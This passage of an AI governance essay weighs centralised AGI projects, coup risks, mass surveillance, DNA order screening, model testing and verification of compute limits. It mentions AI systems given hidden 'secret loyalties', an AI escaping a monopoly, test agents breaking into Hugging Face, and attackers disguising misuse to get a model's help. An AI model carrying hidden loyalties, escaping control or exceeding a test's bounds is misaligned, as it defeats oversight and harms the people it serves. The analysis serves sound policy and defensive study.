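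A single institution can also make consistent rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes what happened when states divided a problem among several bodies. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases that another set of treaties was trying to reduce. The contradiction took decades to resolve. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has become so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid including trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Because the paper is about bodies that make and coordinate rules, its evidence supports a strong regulator more than a single developer.

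### Dangers that all four forms share

Seizing control of a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this protection would disappear if AI could do their jobs.

Suppose that a coup needs 100 people, that each has a 5% chance of refusing, and that one refusal stops it. The coup's chance of success is then 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. Real coups can survive some refusals, so the first figure is too low, but a coup that needs fewer people is still more likely to succeed.

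Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appeared to serve their users while working for one person, and passed this loyalty on to the AIs they helped build. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

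To prevent this, they want developers and governments to adopt rules requiring AIs to refuse to help with a coup. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, and several independent groups would have access to the strongest capabilities. Armed forces would buy their AI from more than one supplier, so that no single developer could disable or misuse all of it.

Central control makes these safeguards harder to apply. An army couldn't buy from several suppliers, and few people outside the monopoly would have enough expertise to audit it. As replacements, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and legally barring the project from buying media companies or lobbying politicians. But these limits would depend on policy rather than on the need to sell good products to survive, so a monopoly could stop sharing its models once it was strong enough to ignore the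 rules.

The danger is greatest in a national project, because the government and the developer would be closely connected. Secrecy would increase the danger. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died. A joint project would have several governments watching one another, although the host country's soldiers would still be nearest to the machines. A coalition could preserve several companies and legislatures, which makes it the least concentrated of the four. A world authority might have the most elaborate checks on paper, but if they failed, no outside state could help.

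Forethought thinks merging all Western AGI projects would probably be bad overall, mainly because of this danger. It stresses how uncertain this conclusion is, and it puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still want a single project. The warning about coups and the analysis of a single project shouldn't count as independent opinions, because Davidson and Hadshar worked on both.

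All four forms also make a single mistake more damaging. If an AI escaped from a monopoly, it might take over whatever power the monopoly had. An honest error could be nearly as bad if nobody outside could notice it. Competing companies have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, because each wants to look more responsible than the others. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership. This would preserve some disagreement, but each extra laboratory would be another target for theft.

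### Dangers that depend on the form

A national project could end the race between American companies and intensify the one with China. It could speed up American work by pooling the companies' chips, and a larger lead over China would leave more time for safety. But bureaucracy might slow the work, and China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

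In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a merger that doubled both would leave safety unchanged. Nobody has measured how a merger would affect either, so Forethought is right to treat the result as unclear. Forethought also points out that if a government creates the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment becomes politically harder however large the lead, an effect the formula leaves out.

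A coalition has the same problem with any powerful country it excludes. Offering to share the benefits might reduce that country's enmity, but pursuing military superiority would increase it. A joint project or world authority largely avoids this race if the United States and China are both founding members. If one of them stays out, a joint project is in practice a larger coalition.

Slowness is mainly a problem for the joint project and the world authority, because many states have to agree on how to set them up. Cihon and colleagues give two examples from trade. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it increases by a factor of about 5 in eight months and nearly 40 million in 91 months. A treaty that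 took 91 months to negotiate would then apply to technology very different from what existed when talks began.

Small groups of countries can move faster, but they leave others out. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth and depth, since strict rules discourage states from joining and lenient ones achieve less. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later left. MAGIC needs both breadth and depth, because a country that stays outside could host the forbidden work. Hausenloy and colleagues hope a few leading countries will begin with national bans and build up to a treaty, but they deliberately do not address political feasibility.

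Institutions can also fail to change once they are established. Lobbyists may find one central body easier to capture than many, although a scattered system also favors powerful countries, which can afford to send delegates to every meeting when poor countries can't. Cihon and colleagues recommend regular renegotiation, or *sunset clauses*, under which rules expire unless members renew them. These would help a regulator adapt. They are riskier for a monopoly on advanced AI, because every government could resume work at once if the members failed to renew the treaty.

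A monopoly also becomes harder to enforce with time. If algorithms go on improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, somebody could match a training run at MAGIC's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP three years later with only about

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit to keep up, but a lower limit covers more companies and universities, and states need a way to check them all. A national project or a coalition can manage without a worldwide limit as long as it keeps its lead.

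Employing staff from many countries also creates a security problem. Bostrom asks how an international laboratory could keep out spies if some of its researchers had diplomatic protection. MAGIC would divide its scientists into separate groups, check their backgrounds and threaten them with prison for leaks. These rules would also make it harder for the scientists to warn the public about a dangerous decision.

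### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people accept most of these objections but still support central control because they expect it to happen regardless. If they are right, it would be better to design a good project early than to let one take shape in an emergency.

Forethought agrees with the advice but doubts the prediction. Training costs are rising, which favours fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and brings in $250 billion, two competitors could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. Governments will probably want a large role for national security reasons, but they could have it through defence contracts, as they do with makers of fighter aircraft.

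The stronger reason to expect a single project is that automated AI research might let the leader get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Forethought proposes several ways to prevent this, including a rule that the leader must sell competitors the weights (the trained parameters) of any model that took ten times less effective compute than its best one. Effective compute is estimated to grow tenfold in about a year at today's rate. The current lead is only a few months, so the rule would hardly affect anyone now. It would begin to matter if one developer got much further ahead, and the lead it allows would shrink to a month if effective compute grew tenfold in a month.

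But a tenfold gap might already be enough for dominance if an intelligence explosion turned a small advantage in compute into a large one in ability. Although the rule is a sensible protection against a dictator, it would protect poorly against the apocalyptic residual because it would put powerful models into more hands, which is what someone worried about "easy nukes" wants to avoid.

### Letting rivals buy a share

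Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to provide some of the benefits of a shared project without a new international institution. Even rival governments could buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. In the single-company version, the company's government could waive antitrust law and let it buy its competitors. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" with improvements, and says he isn't proposing it with great conviction.

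He argues that even unequal share ownership would be fairer than a national project. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If each had an equal stake in such a project and nobody else had any, its *Gini coefficient*, a measure that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything), would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This usefully corrects the idea that public ownership is automatically more inclusive. But it assumes that a national project would give foreigners nothing, and a government that accepted the aim of universal benefit could pay them.

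Owning shares also isn't the same as having control. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and only people from countries that accept common rules can buy those with more than one vote. Suppose a company has 90 million, 9 million and 1 million of each, and a Chinese state fund buys 20 million of the ordinary ones. The fund gets 20% of the profits but only

20 ÷ (90 + 90 + 1,000) ≈ 1.7%

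of the votes. China might accept this if its main concern was income. If it feared American military dominance, it would have little reason to.

Investors would also have to trust the United States not to seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. For example, nine countries could hold one key each, and the data centres would run only while at least four kept sending their approval, so it would take six countries to shut them down. This would give foreign governments more real power than their votes would, provided that the host government couldn't disable the mechanism. But it would be hard to make hardware that a government with physical control of the data centre could never modify.

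Bostrom admits that a stake in an American company is "certainly not enough" today to make rival states abandon their own projects. He thinks it might be enough if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous, or if one American company was so far ahead that competing was plainly futile. Clear evidence of extreme danger would also make a joint project or a treaty much easier to negotiate. If one company had an unbeatable lead, it or the government regulating it would probably already have a decisive strategic advantage, and foreign shareholders could do little to stop either from using it.

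## Could monitoring stop a harmful use in time?

Central control keeps a dangerous technology away from almost everyone, while a monitoring regime leaves it in many hands and tries to stop only the people who misuse it. Bostrom and colleagues mention both in a single footnote, as ways to stabilise the world when a catastrophic coordination failure threatens. The monitoring regime would have to allow "timely detection and interception" of any move to use the technology for destruction. Most law enforcement acts too late for this. Police usually catch a murderer after the murder and rely on the threat of punishment to deter others, which doesn't help if a single successful attack can devastate civilisation.

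### Four steps against the clock

A monitor has to observe an act, recognise that it is dangerous, decide what to do and intervene, all before the attacker finishes. Suppose a camera records the act immediately, software takes a minute to classify it, an official takes ten minutes to decide, and the police take fifteen to arrive. That 26-minute response could stop an attacker who needs weeks in a laboratory, but not one who can put a weapon together in 20 minutes.

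According to Bostrom, whether monitoring can stop a destructive use in time depends on how long the use takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from behaviour that people want to allow. Growing a pathogen is slow, which helps an observer, but much of the work looks like ordinary biology. In the "easy nukes" story, a camera could show the glass, the metal and the battery, but assembling them might take minutes and look like mending a lamp. A camera would show almost nothing of a cyberattack by AI agents, though the computers that run the agents may keep a record of it. Bostrom still finds it plausible that a state making full use of today's surveillance technology could handle a considerable part of the Type 1 range, in which individuals can easily cause mass destruction.

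Small failures at each step add up. If each of the four steps works 99% of the time, the whole chain works

0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 96%

of the time. Out of 8,000 attempts, about 315 would get through.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where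 other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

Encryption wouldn't protect anyone's secrets from this system, because the tag would see whatever its wearer typed or read on a screen. As protections, Bostrom adds software that blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and he has both people and AI watch the officers. He chose the Orwellian names in this thought experiment to remind readers how else somebody could use such a system.

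He suggests that the system could be cheap. If it cost about $140 a year to monitor one person, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For today's 8 billion people the bill is

8 billion × $140 = $1.12 trillion a year.

The International Monetary Fund publishes world GDP both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. On the figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the shares are:

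| How one measures world GDP | 2019, when the paper appeared | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 1.3% of $88.5 trillion | 0.9% of $126.3 trillion |
| Purchasing power parity | 0.8% of $140.6 trillion | 0.5% of $222.8 trillion |

The claim was right in 2019 only at purchasing power parity, but it is now right at market exchange rates too. Inflation explains part of the change, and it would presumably raise the price of the tags as well. Market rates are probably the better measure for chips and cameras, which countries buy on a world market, and purchasing power parity is probably better for the wages of local officers.

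The bigger weakness is that $140 is a hypothetical price. Bostrom doesn't calculate it from the cost of cameras, data and staff. It would also be a much heavier burden for poor countries. A country that produces $1,000 per person would have to spend 14% of its income on tags, so richer countries would almost certainly have to pay for it.

The monitoring system has to cover nearly everybody. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and each of them who lives outside the system succeeds, then keeping the expected number of successes below 0.01 means leaving fewer than 10,000 people worldwide unmonitored. Bostrom accepts that a state that refused to join because its constitution protects privacy would be in the position of a failed state that harbours terrorists, however well it governed itself otherwise.

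Tags on citizens also wouldn't stop a government that wanted to race to superintelligence. Stopping a government requires somebody to check what states do with their computing power, which is a separate problem.

### How many attacks can it miss?

Suppose that 8,000 people, one in a million, each make one serious attempt. If their chances of evading the system are independent, the results are:

| Share of attempts intercepted | Expected successes | Chance that nobody succeeds |
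|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

To keep the expected number of successes below 0.01, the system may miss at most

0.01 ÷ 8,000 = 1 in 800,000,

so it has to intercept more than 99.9998% of attempts. If new attackers made another 8,000 attempts every year, even this standard would allow about one success per century.

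How reliable monitoring must be depends on the weapon. If each attack destroys one city, intercepting 99% of 8,000 attacks reduces the loss from 8,000 cities to 80, which is still dreadful but far better. If one attack can kill billions, intercepting 99% is close to useless. The number of attempts matters too. If only 80 of the 8,000 potential attackers made a competent attempt, intercepting just under 99.99% would be enough.

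The assumption of independence overstates the system's reliability. Many attackers could exploit the same blind spot, so a system that had caught everyone for ten years might miss dozens in a week. A good record would therefore be limited evidence that the system was reliable enough.

### Eight million false alarms

Now suppose that the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the population each year. That gives

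8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million false alarms,

or about 22,000 a day. Even if it also flagged all 8,000 attackers, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% per person per year is very demanding. It allows an average of one false alarm per person every 1,000 years. At 16 waking hours a day, that is one in about 5.8 million hours of monitoring ordinary activities such as cooking, gardening or repairing a bicycle.

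Staffing would be the easier part. If an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm and worked 1,700 hours a year, fewer than 800 officers could review all 8 million alarms a year. If the software wrongly flagged everyone once a year, a thousand times as often, the job would take about 800,000 officers. Bostrom also imagines sending each suspicious feed, anonymized, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten think it deserves investigation. With 8 million alarms a year, each person on Earth would watch about one video every ten years. That would spread the power to accuse, but 100 strangers may not answer within the 26 minutes of the earlier example.

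Deciding what to do with the people behind the alarms is harder. Bostrom expects that, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Here the ratio is a thousand to one, so an alarm alone couldn't justify an arrest even by that standard. Officers would first have to clear nine-tenths of the innocent people without also clearing the guilty. An officer who has just seen 999 false alarms will find it easy to dismiss the next one. If officers wrongly cleared even one real attacker in a thousand, their miss rate would be 800 times the permitted rate.

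Bostrom mentions a cheaper version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. With 8 million people on the list, the cost falls to about $1.1 billion a year. But if the list left out 1% of the attackers, 80 of them would be unmonitored and free to act.

### Screening DNA orders

Bostrom himself thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial solutions in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. Control points make it possible to monitor something an attacker needs without having to monitor people's lives. A false alarm there usually means a delayed order or a refused answer rather than a police visit.

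The clearest example is synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it online by sending a company the sequence they want. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his check these orders. The company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. One company therefore carries out all four steps of interception, and it can take as long as it likes because the attacker doesn't have the DNA until it is delivered.

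However, screening costs money and loses customers, and until recently companies in the United States did it voluntarily. A company that skips screening may win the orders that others turn down. This is another race to the bottom, which is why Gammack wants the government to regulate his own industry.

AI has made comparison with known sequences less reliable. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, so that the sequence changed but the function might survive. DNA companies' screening software couldn't reliably detect the new versions. Four of those companies took part in the work, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper. The team then wrote patches that greatly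 improved detection.

WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that researchers tested more than 75,000 variants and that even the patched software missed a small fraction. If that fraction were 1%, about 750 sequences would get through. They wouldn't necessarily all be working toxins, since a sequence that gets past the software may still do nothing when made. It is encouraging that defenders looked for the weakness before anyone was known to have used it, and that they had a fix ready when they published.

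Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that on 13 October the US government's standard for screening DNA would switch from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Eleven days before the change, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the standard.

On 5 November the government went further with a new policy that requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

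The policy has large gaps, however, because it doesn't cover researchers without federal money or anyone outside the United States. It also exempts sequences below a minimum length from screening, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a determined attacker could exploit this. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA without ordering any, and that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. Bostrom would have avoided that last problem by having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, rather than letting everyone buy the machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must carry out the policy, and Endy doubts that it will get enough money.

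Congress could extend DNA order screening to all American customers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges. In January, two senators introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test screening tools.

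Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen too. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill, and the British government has promised to consider making it compulsory, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026).

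Screening only part of the DNA market can do much less than it appears to. Suppose that companies with 90% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If attackers chose companies at random, this would stop about 86% of them. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen will order from one of them, and the other companies' screening will make no difference. Screening in a few countries therefore protects quite well against accidents and careless attackers, but screening protects well against patient attackers only when almost nobody sells unscreened DNA.

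### Testing a model before release

For AI, the earliest control point is the decision to release a model. Testers try to make the model help with an attack, both with its safeguards and without them, and compare the results with a threshold set in advance. The developer can then release the model, restrict it or withhold it.

Such tests can change a decision, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a test also led to harm in 2026, when agents taking part in it broke into Hugging Face, so testing a dangerous model requires a secure environment as well as a good test.

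A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts. Testers who try 1,000 times will see no failure with probability

0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 90%.

If 8,000 attackers then try 100 times each, they can expect 80 failures in total. Testers can do better by searching for weak points, but so can attackers, who have more time. People may also build tools around a released model that make it more capable than it was when tested. So testing catches obvious dangers before anyone can misuse them, but somebody still has to monitor how the model is used after release.

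### Watching users at the provider

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it. It can ask who its customers are and reserve the most dangerous abilities for those with a good reason to use them, such as a hospital's security team. Software can check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and the company can refuse a request, close an account or call the police. Because the attacker is using the model to carry out the attack, the company can stop it partway through by no longer answering, which is faster than waiting for the police to arrive.

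Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually detailed example. That September, the company noticed that a group, which it believed to be backed by the Chinese state, was using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts and warned the targets. By then the attackers had broken into a few of them. They had got the model to help mainly by making their work look legitimate.

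This is a respectable result against espionage, because the company limited the damage and learned how to recognise the next attempt. But catching the attackers after a few successes would be a complete failure if they had a weapon that needed to work only once. The example also shows that recognising harmful use is probably the weakest step. A company sees every word its customers type, but a security expert and a burglar may make the same request, and harmful work can look harmless one piece at a time. Identity checks help because a request from a known hospital is less suspicious than the same request from a new account using someone else's name, but they also shut out some honest people who can't prove who they are.

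### How long does control at the provider last?

Monitoring depends on the attacker having to use the company's computers. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a provider.

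If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, the provider can control access to it until about May. After that, an attacker who is refused can get the same ability elsewhere. The same lag applies to each new model, so providers control only the newest abilities.

Four months is an average over general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may take longer to spread, especially if the makers of open-weight models leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Large models also need expensive chips, which most lone attackers don't have, but this obstacle is shrinking. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the cost of running a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that first becomes possible in January with $10,000 of computing would need about $6,300 in May and $2,500 the following January.

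The lag is therefore most valuable as a warning. Software companies can use it to repair the flaws that a new model finds, and DNA companies can use it to patch their screening, but they have to be quick. The new American policy on DNA takes 340 days to come fully into force, nearly three times as long as the lag. If a closed model made that policy urgent on the day the government announced it, open-weight models would catch up more than seven months before the policy was fully in force.

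A developer can give defenders more warning by telling them what it finds before it releases a model. If the four months run from one public release to the next, two months of early notice would extend them to six. Governments could also require tests before anyone publishes a model's weights. These tests would matter even more than tests of closed models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. This requirement would work only if every country with a capable developer took part.

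### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Providers monitor their customers, but they also have powerful models they haven't released. Outside evaluators working inside a company could test these models, look at how staff use them, and check whether managers ignored a warning. They might notice a danger months before release, while there is still plenty of time to act.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in, but neither has yet published results that would show how well this works. The incidents at both companies in 2026 suggest that there are problems for evaluators to find.

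The evaluators' usefulness will depend on details that a promise can leave unspecified. If they see only the models the company chooses, or can't publish anything without its permission, they are closer to consultants than inspectors. If the company can end their contract, they may hesitate to raise an alarm that would delay a product worth billions. Even with full access, they can only observe, recognise a problem and perhaps advise. The company still decides whether to intervene and carries out any intervention, unless a government gives the evaluators the power to stop a project. They also cover only the companies that let them in, and developers with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

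### Repression, and who creates the attackers

A monitoring system that can find bomb-makers can also be used to find dissidents. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who believe that everything they do is recorded might also become more guarded and conventional, even if nobody punished them.

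He replies that his argument supports only a narrow ability to suppress acts that a very large majority of people strongly condemn. This fairly limits the argument, but not the cameras. A tag that can record somebody assembling a weapon can record a political meeting just as clearly. Only software separates the two uses, and the next government can change it.

Leaving the system switched off until an emergency only partly protects against abuse. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the authorities turn on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. The cameras would still be there if someone who wanted to abuse them came to power. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and agrees that building such a system is a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

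Surveillance might also create new attackers, as Ćirković fears. Whether this defeats the purpose depends on how well the system works. If it intercepts a share *q* of all attempts, it reduces the number of successes unless it multiplies the number of attackers by more than

1 ÷ (1 − *q*).

A system that catches 99% of attackers would make things worse only if it multiplied their number more than a hundredfold, which is hard to believe. One that catches half makes things worse if it more than doubles their number. So the worst system is an oppressive one that doesn't work very well, and any real Panopticon would probably pass through that stage while its builders were still fixing it. Ćirković also suggests that people radicalised by oppression may be easier to win back than other extremists, because they began with a moral objection to a real wrong. Narrow control points, such as a company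 asking customers why they want a particular piece of DNA, will radicalise few people.

### Can safeguards prevent abuse?

To guard against abuse, Bostrom proposes *structured transparency*, which means designing a monitoring system so that each user learns only what they legitimately need to know, and so that it runs only with the permission of several independent parties. At an AI company, for example, software could scan every conversation but show an employee only the suspicious passage, without the customer's name. A court or an outside body would have to agree before anyone saw the name, and evaluators could check a random sample of cases to see whether the company had been using the system to find its critics instead of criminals. Cryptography can enforce some of these rules, so that officials can't simply ignore them.

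These safeguards reduce reliability. Suppose five independent bodies vote on each request to identify a suspect. Each has a 95% chance of approving a genuine request in time and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Votes needed | Genuine requests approved in time | Abusive requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 99.99997% | 41% |

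Only the last of these rules is reliable enough to intercept 99.9998% of attacks, but it also approves two in five abusive requests. Better institutions would improve the results in every row, but the trade-off would remain, because each extra check that can stop an abuse can also delay a rescue. In practice, the five bodies might also fail together, since a government that has captured the courts will probably have captured the inspectors too.

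A monitoring system can therefore have strong safeguards only if it can tolerate some misses. This favours screening DNA orders and watching for misuse at AI companies, where a day's delay is usually harmless and no single control has to stop every attack. The High-tech Panopticon needs extreme reliability because it is meant for cases in which nothing else would work.

Bostrom also argues that building a system like this carefully, in calm times, might lower the risk of totalitarianism if a frightened government would otherwise throw one together after the first disaster. This is possible, but it assumes that the safeguards survive the emergency. A frightened government that inherited the careful system could quickly remove them, and would already have working tags on 8 billion people.

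## Could states check one another's compliance with limits on AI?

If rival governments agree to limit AI, each will need *verification*, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement without relying on their word.

Verification between states can be much less reliable than a system for catching lone attackers, because a government that cheats has something to lose. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each government gets 0.5 if both hold back, 0.6 if it races alone and 0.05 if both race. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of exposing a secret project early, and the other side then races too. Cheating pays less than keeping the agreement if

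0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q* < 0.5, or *q* > 18%.

A government that gave no weight to catastrophe would get 0.8 from racing alone and 0.35 if both raced, so to deter it, inspectors would need a 67% chance of exposing its project. That is still far below the 99.9998% that the High-tech Panopticon would need. But inspectors have to expose the project before it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because after that the other side can no longer respond.

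### Why chips are easier to check than software

Limits on computing power would probably be easier for states to check than limits on AI systems' abilities, code or data. Computing power comes from physical machines, and training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. People can copy code and data in minutes and hide them on a small disk, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

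AI chips are expensive and come from very few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common chip, at about $500,000. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

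However, inspectors have to check how people use chips as well as how many there are. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for verifying AI rules, Shavit (2023) points out that a useful model and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. He compares the hardware to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for a bomb.

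### Checking a training run afterwards

Shavit's design has three parts. First, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model held in its memory. A model's weights change throughout training, so these snapshots help identify the run that produced them. Second, the chip's owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector picks a snapshot, the owner has to produce the record of the run it came from, and the two sides check that retraining from that record would lead to the same weights. They can do much of this with *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, so the owner doesn't have to hand over the model. Third, the countries that make chips track every new one, so that nobody can build up a secret supply.

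Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 102 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − 0.971<sup>102</sup> ≈ 95%.

If the run used only 4,800 chips, they would need to examine about 620, which is still manageable. This assumes that the owner can't tamper with the snapshots. The method also covers only chips that the country has declared, so it can't detect those in a secret data centre.

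Shavit acknowledges other gaps in his system. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find or modify them all. People could also train smaller models on gaming computers, and anyone could copy a finished model without leaving a trace. He considers it ethically unacceptable to close these gaps by policing personal computers, so he intends the system only for the largest training runs.

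### What is ready and what needs years of work

Later research added ways to check chips that can't keep trustworthy records of their own. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that declared chips did what their owner claims and that nobody is using undeclared ones. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The table combines these with the inspections and registers that Scher and colleagues propose.

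| Method | What it can reveal | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | how many chips a country should have | largely, because few companies make them | smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | whether declared chips are running | yes | inspectors may learn secrets |
| Satellite images and power records | large hidden data centres | yes, as a supplement | they miss small sites and can't show what chips compute |
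| Devices on the cables between chips | whether the traffic matches the declared work | no | both sides have to trust the device |
| Power sensors, with partial reruns of the work | whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | no | an owner could design fake work to pass the test |
| Security features inside chips | what each chip computed | no | the supplier may have built in a back door |
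| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | almost any violation | mostly | a small, loyal team may keep the secret |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features for checking compliance would need two to five years of development to withstand a capable government that feared being caught. Weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought two to five additional years was the most relevant estimate. Devices outside the chip could be easier to add to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around those too until researchers have done much more work.

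Physical access can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections can often replace technology that isn't available yet. An inspector in a data centre can confirm without any special chip that the machines are off. Another fairly simple method relies on the fact that chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors replace the cables between chips with slower ones, the owner can still answer customers' questions but can't train a large new model.

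States will resist inspections that expose their secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without this exposure. An earlier and much larger study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines several possible agreements and how states might verify them. According to the think tank IAPS, whose staff contributed to the study, it makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. These assumptions are sensible because a method that works only between friendly governments would be of little use to the United States and China.

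The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. If whistleblowers, interviews and spying each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and these chances were independent, then together they would have a chance of

1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 87.5%,

well above the 67% in the earlier example. But they probably aren't independent. A government that put a few dozen loyal scientists in an isolated laboratory would weaken all three methods at once. This is a reason to keep working on the technical methods, which don't depend on anybody's loyalty.

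Verification could also create dangers. For example, a foreign government that could switch off a country's chips remotely could do so during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. They also want to limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips, which would exempt most researchers and businesses.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

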